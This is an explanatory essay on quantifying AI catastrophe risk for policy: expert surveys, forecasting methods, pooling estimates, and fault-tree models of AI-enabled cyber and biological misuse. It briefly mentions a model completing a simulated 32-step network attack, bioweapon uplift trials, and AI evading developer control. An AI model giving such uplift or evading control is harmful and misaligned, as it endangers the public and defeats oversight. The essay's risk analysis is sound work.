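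A sceptic and a worried friend could bet on extinction by reversing the usual order of payment. The sceptic gives the friend $100 now, and the friend repays it with interest in ten years if the world still exists. At an ordinary interest rate of 3%, the repayment would be $134. A friend who sees a 10% chance that there will be nobody to repay should agree to repay up to $149. But someone who has no fear of AI and normally borrows at 4% would agree to $148, so it is hard to tell from the repayment whether a person sees a 10% chance of extinction or just borrows at a slightly higher rate.

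Forecasts of ordinary events are easier to check than forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but only across many forecasts. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right. If rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days with that forecast, the service is well calibrated. Forecasting contests also use scores such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

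Extinction forecasts are hard to check, even by waiting for the outcome. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. The first gives survival a 99.62% chance and the second gives it a 97% chance. These differ by a factor of only 1.03, so survival would be almost no evidence about which forecaster had judged the risk better.

### The tournament of 2022

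Those two percentages come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the forecasts for the country-by-country valuation of deaths described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting politics and world events, mostly over short periods) and 89 experts in various risks. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the organisers offered them money for persuading others.

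The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but it encourages accuracy only if people who think harder get closer to the truth.

The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Forecasters also disagreed within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate. The forecasting tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so these answers don't show what either group thinks now.

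The organisers later checked the participants' short-range forecasts against events. They found no meaningful relationship between the accuracy of an expert's forecasts and the size of the long-range risk that expert had stated. The experts' track records therefore did not help in choosing between the high risk figures and the low ones.

A side experiment raises a more basic doubt, because the estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, they then asked people from the same sample again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

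The first answer is 600,000 times the second. With a world population of 8 billion, the first implies 160 million expected deaths and the second fewer than 300. People with a settled estimate would not change it this much because the question's format changed. Experts' answers may depend less on format than college graduates' answers do, but most surveys of experts also ask for percentages, and few people answer such a question with 0.00001%.

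For a smaller follow-up, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of their disagreement. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that the "sceptics" put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and the "concerned" put it at 0.25; discussion barely moved either group.

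The concerned group gave more weight to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics to how slowly sweeping changes usually happen. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These are general habits of thought, so a single fact about AI was unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The groups' estimates were closer for the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or well-being.

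### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys give higher numbers, but they ask about several different events.

| Event | Who answered | By when | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | 10% |
| AI causes the death of over 10% of the world's people within five years | AI experts, mid-2026 | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
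| Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over a million deaths or $100bn in losses | AI experts, late 2025 | 2030 | 21.5% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100bn in damage | AI experts, mid-2026 | 2050 | 62% |

The first row comes from the best-known survey series, run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median answer of 5% to this question. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

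That doubling of the median may overstate how much researchers' answers changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If one respondent in fifty had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, but researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. The organisers argue in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate their method. Even a perfect sample would only show what researchers believe, though, and the same researchers gave odd answers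 elsewhere. They expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, yet did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the talk began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Neither people who attend a talk on AI risk nor people who choose a career in AI are typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

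The second and fourth rows come from a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel's first big report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that only about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so picking the right expert would still leave a wide range.

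The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed its panel in May and June 2026. Experts considered one world where progress is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and another where progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Their median estimate of the risk by 2050 was 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. These two estimates are more useful to a government than a single P(doom) because they separate how dangerous advanced AI would be from how soon anyone will build it. But a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments hold it back, so the estimates don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold.

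The third row comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical precautions in place, the number of risks above 10% fell to five. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, as NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports.

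The Delphi study and the panel are hard to reconcile. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe that must cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, has less time to happen, and arises from only one kind of risk. They may have been counting losses that build up over several years rather than in a single event. Otherwise one of the two groups is badly wrong, and what happens by 2031 will give some indication of which.

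Most of these questions also don't specify a baseline, which is what an impact assessment needs most. A forecaster's P(doom) includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose she says 1% because she expects strict regulation, and would say 5% without it. If a minister decides not to regulate because the risk is only 1%, her estimate would become 5%. Williams at least states the condition for the 70% estimate.

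A person's view about policy also doesn't show what probability they assign to catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that view with a P(doom) of 1% or 50%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

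In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If nobody knows how to estimate the probability, it isn't clear how a government should use the 10% figure.

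Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use probabilities of an AI catastrophe to make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. But they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and it can't offer one if the forecaster can't justify the probability. They look for that justification in past cases, in theory and in the forecaster's track record.

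An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

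Even a large reference class may contain no events close in scale to the one being estimated. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks become rarer in a regular way. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over fifty years. But the deadliest attacks in the data killed a few thousand people, and the trend has to be extended to 8 billion deaths. If it curves slightly downward over that range, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

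A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have counted thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as the energy rises. AI has no tested theory of this kind. Some forecasters assume that a machine will need about as much computation as a human brain and estimate when it will be affordable. That is shaky in itself, and it does not address whether people would lose control of the machine. (Others multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, which requires a judgement at every step.)

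The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an alien landing, and that human extinction from AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, and another, G, who is identical except that G never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to show a reliably better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion to show a reliably better Brier score.

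Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million takes only a few hundred comparable events, because out of 300 events with a real 1% chance, at least one will happen 95% of the time. There aren't a few hundred events comparable to an AI catastrophe. This is the reference class problem again, and the point about scoring adds less to it than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

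They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and forecasting as a hobby attracts people who worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, which pushes forecasts upwards. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%. This last objection is weak, because the average is also the figure needed to calculate an expected loss.

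Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help whatever the level of risk.

### Replies

Critics pointed out that unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is low. If nobody can tell whether it is 0.01% or 10%, it could still be 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle. Many people hold the opposite one for dangerous products, that the manufacturer must first show they are safe, and neither principle is evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

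Another reply is that a government can't avoid having a probability, even if it refuses to state one. An official who turns down a safety rule acts as though the risk is too small to justify the cost. But as with implied prices, the decision shows at most whether the official's probability is above or below the level that would justify the rule. If the risk would justify the rule at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, the official doesn't have to choose between them.

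Verbal estimates also have problems, because they can hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed to the wording. Numbers prevent that kind of false agreement, but readers can still interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

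Defenders also say that stating a figure makes a forecaster accountable. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February, and anyone can look up who was closer. Forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way when the questions resolve soon, as with the Delphi study's forecasts for 2030. This kind of checking works much less well for extinction, because the tournament's experts showed no link between short-range accuracy and long-range pessimism.

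Stating probabilities as numbers can also immediately reveal a mistake that a word like "negligible" would hide. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The probability of an attack followed by catastrophe is then 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. This is ten times her total for catastrophe by any route, so at least one of her numbers has to change.

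These replies give good reasons for experts to state figures and explain them, but not for an official to use one of those figures in an expected-loss calculation as though it came from fire-service records.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes that experts report more than one number. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

Only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two faces are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars. He calls the resulting 4/6 Plausibility, the share that the evidence has not ruled out. Someone who had to name a single probability might go by the three visible faces, one of which has a star, and say 1/3.

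Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The statistician Glenn Shafer set out the mathematics behind this approach in 1976, building on work by Arthur Dempster.

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
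| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert A: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert B: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Suppose two experts both answer 25% in a survey. Expert A claims to understand the situation fully, like someone who knows that exactly one face of a four-sided die has a star. Further research would not change A's mind, so a policymaker who trusts A might as well decide now. Expert B has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who trusts B has a strong reason to pay for research, because even a modest amount could move the 25% a long way in either direction.

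The same approach can show what a disagreement is about. The sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25 could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Then both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but differ over how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

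The questions are useful and take almost no effort to ask. The arithmetic is less convincing. Lohn's formula for probability ignores I, the ignorance term, so it gives a 100% probability of catastrophe for an expert with a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and none against, [0.001, 0, 0.999]. A common alternative divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Expert A would still be at 25%, but expert B would be at 49.9%, so the two agree under Lohn's formula but not under the alternative.

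The same expert estimates can also give different results depending on how the analyst combines them. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the analyst treats them as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives 0.042 for both measures. Under the same assumption, Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange and varied results and calls this an important shortcoming.

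Lohn also concedes that experts would still be guessing, and that they have had more practice at guessing probabilities. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, expert B's Belief gives an expected loss of $10 billion and the Plausibility gives $9.97 trillion. That range reflects how little B knows, but an agency can't use it to decide whether to adopt a rule that costs $100 billion. Almost any poorly understood danger will have a Plausibility close to 1, because nobody has collected evidence against it. Lohn expects that such high numbers may lead to bolder policy. If so, officials would be responding to their own ignorance rather than to evidence of danger, though that may sometimes be sensible.

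### Averaging estimates that differ by factors of hundreds

An agency that wants a single probability from several experts has to pool their estimates. When the estimates are close together, the method hardly matters. For 9% and 11%, the arithmetic mean (add the estimates and divide by two) is 10%, and the geometric mean (multiply them and take the square root) is 9.95%. The method matters a great deal for the sceptics and the concerned group, whose estimates differ by a factor of 250.

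| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.55% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25.05% | 2.2% |

For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the first row gives an expected loss of about $1.3 trillion with the arithmetic mean and $160 billion with the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates and very little on the lowest. In the second row, the sceptics' estimates are divided by a thousand, which lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.05 percentage points but divides the geometric mean by about 32. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were.

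The arithmetic and geometric means suit different assumptions about why the two groups disagree. If an official thinks that one group is right but has no idea which, the chance of catastrophe is half of 0.1% plus half of 25%, which is the arithmetic mean, about 12.6%. The geometric mean, about 1.6%, makes more sense if both groups have read the same evidence and misjudged it by similar factors in opposite directions. It implies that the sceptics' estimate is about 16 times too low and the concerned group's about 16 times too high.

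Lohn prefers a version of the geometric mean, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who have assessed the same evidence. The simple geometric mean gives 1.6% for catastrophe and 86.6% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%. Logarithmic pooling scales both up, to 1.8% and 98.2%. Unlike arithmetic averaging, it also gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as they all agree how strong that evidence is.

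Many surveys report a median, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. But an expected loss calculated from a median ignores how high the upper half of the answers goes. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, using the mean of 18.3% instead of the median of 10% would nearly double the estimated benefit of any rule that removed a fixed share of the risk.

Pooling estimates works best when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, including earlier surveys and articles about them, so their agreement is weak evidence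 about the risk. People who work on AI risk also read one another's estimates. An agency that pools their figures should therefore publish each expert's estimate and reasons with the pooled result, so readers can see how many separate judgements went into it.

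## Can the risk be built up from parts that are easier to estimate?

Anyone who states a P(doom) has to judge the whole path to a catastrophe at once. Engineers who assess reactors and aircraft split an accident into smaller events, estimate how likely each is, and combine the estimates. Since 2025 several research groups have tried the same approach on AI, mostly for cases where someone uses an AI system to harm others.

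### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in 100 when needed. Engineers connect the two failures with an AND gate. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If either pump's failure were enough to cause the accident, engineers would use an OR gate, and the probability would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or about 2%.

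An event tree starts with an initial fault and works forward through the failures that could follow. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in 10. Radiation would escape by this route about once in a million years. Engineers can't observe a reactor long enough to measure that rate directly, but they can test parts such as the pumps to estimate how often they fail.

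The US nuclear regulator published the first large study of this kind in 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Aviation regulators rely on similar calculations. They want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a new design for that long before selling it, so manufacturers calculate how often such failures would happen from the failure rates of parts.

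The arithmetic goes wrong when parts share a cause of failure. If both pumps depend on one power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the reactor loses its cooling about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. In 1978 a review panel supported the 1975 study's methods but found its stated uncertainty much too small. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

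### From reactors to attackers

SaferAI, a French research organisation, has adapted the method to AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Analysts first choose a scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, a target and a method. They then estimate the harm that attackers would do in a year with little or no help from AI:

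Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the annual harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of attackers to 150, attempts per attacker to 12, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $250,000, the annual harm rises to $36 million, even though no factor has risen by more than 60%. The uplift from AI (the increase in what attackers can do because they have it) adds $26 million a year.

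An official can count as a rule's benefit only the part of that $26 million the rule would remove, because attackers in the baseline already have AI.

Murray and colleagues used two public tests of hacking skill to tie the factors to something measurable. They asked experts to estimate each factor, supposing that attackers had an AI system able to solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

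Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

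In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The factors are multiplied together, so if three of them are each 70% too low, the correct total is about 37 times the estimate. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were far higher than the simulated experts', in places more than ten times as high, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

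According to the simulated experts, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large firms, the expected harm fell. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. The rest came from the width of their ranges. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is:

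(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an estimator puts the number of attackers without AI at most likely 20, but possibly anywhere from 10 to 300, which gives an average of 65. With AI, the estimator puts the number at most likely 25, within a range of 15 to 60, which gives an average of 29. The most likely number has risen, yet the expected harm has more than halved because the second range is narrower.

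Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. This is a reasonable use for such a model, because an expert who thinks the total is wrong has to say which factor is wrong.

### An extra $67.9 billion a year

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to compare AI companies' safety policies. The companies promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, but they define "dangerous enough" differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic's policy has no threshold. The paper proposes expected harm per year as a common measure for misuse.

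They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, then add the harm from the extra attacks that would be possible if anyone could use a powerful model. Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. For phishing, which tricks people into revealing their passwords, they assume 16 million extra attempts a year, a 12% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $19.2 billion a year.

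| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume crime, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $260bn | $49.7bn |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on infrastructure | $90bn | $0.2bn |
| Total | $500bn | $67.9bn |

The added harm falls to $13.6 billion if the $500 billion is really $100 billion, and rises to $135.8 billion if it is $1 trillion. This range covers only the uncertainty in the starting figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the other inputs themselves as illustrations.

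Only one input, the success rate for attacks on large firms, comes from testing Mythos Preview itself. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, so the paper sets the rate at 60%. A separate calculation, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. The paper reports both figures but doesn't explain the sevenfold gap. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

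Under these assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point for unacceptable harm. The dollar figure therefore can't show a regulator which models need stronger safeguards, since weak and strong models alike far exceed the reference point. Anterola and colleagues instead propose tightening safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate reliably above zero. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

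The $67.9 billion estimate omits two effects, one that would raise it and one that would lower it. It covers only additional attacks, so it leaves out any increase in the success rates of criminals who were already active. If AI raised those rates to the levels assumed for the new attacks in the first two rows of the table, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The estimate also leaves out defenders, who can use AI to find and repair weaknesses. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

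Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm that would remain if the company restricted access to the model. Limiting access to vetted customers would cut the added harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion. A government considering a vetting rule would count that difference as the benefit, but it depends almost entirely on assumed exposure rates. Anterola and colleagues assume, for example, that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled criminals and 99.1% of the harm from those who attack large firms. If a little over three times as much harm got through, the total would pass $1 billion. They call these rates targets for auditors to check, because nobody has measured them.

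### Biological weapons and automated research

Anterola and colleagues give no total for biological weapons. Cybercrime leaves victims, insurance claims and police reports, so an analyst can compare each factor with some record, however poor. Sophisticated biological attacks, by contrast, have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success are all hypothetical. Experts can still estimate them, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

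Experiments can test a few of the parts. A 2024 exercise at RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from teams with access to a language model and those from teams with only the internet. Later trials by Anthropic found larger effects. Participants with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

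Even a reliable result of this kind would not measure the change in overall risk. If an attack requires several stages and AI raises the chance of completing one of them from 50% to 100%, the chance of completing the whole attack at most doubles. The stages that matter most are the ones where attackers usually fail, and in biological attacks these involve physical work that a written test does not measure well. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate AI's effect on those stages. They also warn that laboratory automation may be making them easier.

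Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research differently from misuse because it has no particular victim or method of attack. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up so much that defences against every other danger fell behind, and people might understand new models less well. This has no precedent, and they do not think anyone can yet model how it would lead to harm. They propose measuring the speed of progress instead. A company would cross the threshold if AI caused its models to improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months.

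Anthropic's combined index of test scores rose 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. Between two earlier Anthropic models it rose about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. An inspector can use this result to decide when to visit, but it can't go into a cost-benefit analysis because nobody knows how many deaths or dollars a point on the index represents.

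### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have also set thresholds. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, covers any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no common limit on risk.

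New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 victims, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Anterola and colleagues give thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for both states.

The two halves of the threshold are fairly consistent. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million. But the law counts a serious injury the same as a death, which a cost-benefit analysis would not do.

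These laws specify the size of a harm but not its probability. A $1 billion incident has an expected loss of $100 million if its probability is 1 in 10, and $1,000 if its probability is 1 in a million. Developers and regulators have to decide which risks matter using the words "foreseeable and material", and they could disagree by a factor of thousands about how probable a harm must be to count.

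The $1 billion in the law therefore differs from the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues borrow from it as a reference point, as they acknowledge. Most of their $67.9 billion comes from millions of small crimes, none of which would come near the legal threshold.

### An epidemic forecast as an annual expected loss

The Forecasting Research Institute split the risk in a simpler way in its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They did not divide an attack into stages. They asked for the probability under different conditions, and the median expert answered:

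- 0.3% as the baseline
- 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems
- 0.4% if AI reached that level but companies screened orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse

Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but by the time the institute published the study, a test had found that an existing model had already reached it.

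Unlike a single P(doom), the last two answers compare a world without safeguards to a world with them. The difference is 1.1 percentage points a year. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, that means 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million per death, the safeguards are worth:

1.1% × 100,000 × $14.1m = $15.5bn a year

The table changes one input at a time.

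| Change to the calculation | Value of the safeguards per year |
|---|---|
| None | $15.5bn |
| Use the health department's low or high value of a death | $7.3bn or $23.7bn |
| Safeguards lower the risk only to 1.0% | $7.1bn |
| Count only American deaths, at 4% of the total | $0.6bn |
| The epidemic kills 7 million people, about the official toll of Covid-19 | $1,086bn |
| The epidemic kills 20 million people | $3,102bn |

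The result depends most on the number of deaths, for which the forecast gives only a minimum. An epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people could kill 150,000 or 50 million, and the expected loss depends on the average across all those possibilities. The second most important factor is whose deaths officials count. If the safeguards cost $10 billion a year, they pass the test when everyone's deaths are counted, but when only American deaths are counted, they fail unless the typical epidemic is much larger than the minimum.

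The experts' probabilities matter less in this table than in most arguments about AI risk. Asking for them in pairs does not make them more accurate, but it makes the policy question harder to forget, since an expert who says 1.5% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them has also estimated how well the safeguards would work.

### Writing the disaster before pricing it

An analyst can only estimate a scenario that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for frontier AI this limit is a more basic problem than missing probabilities. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. To move events out of the last group, they propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be.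 Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the teams would start again.

In its simplest form, their model treats losses as insurers often do. A random number of events, N, happens in a given period, and each event causes a loss Z:

Total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If the size of the losses does not depend on how many events occur, the expected total loss is the average number of events times the average loss per event.

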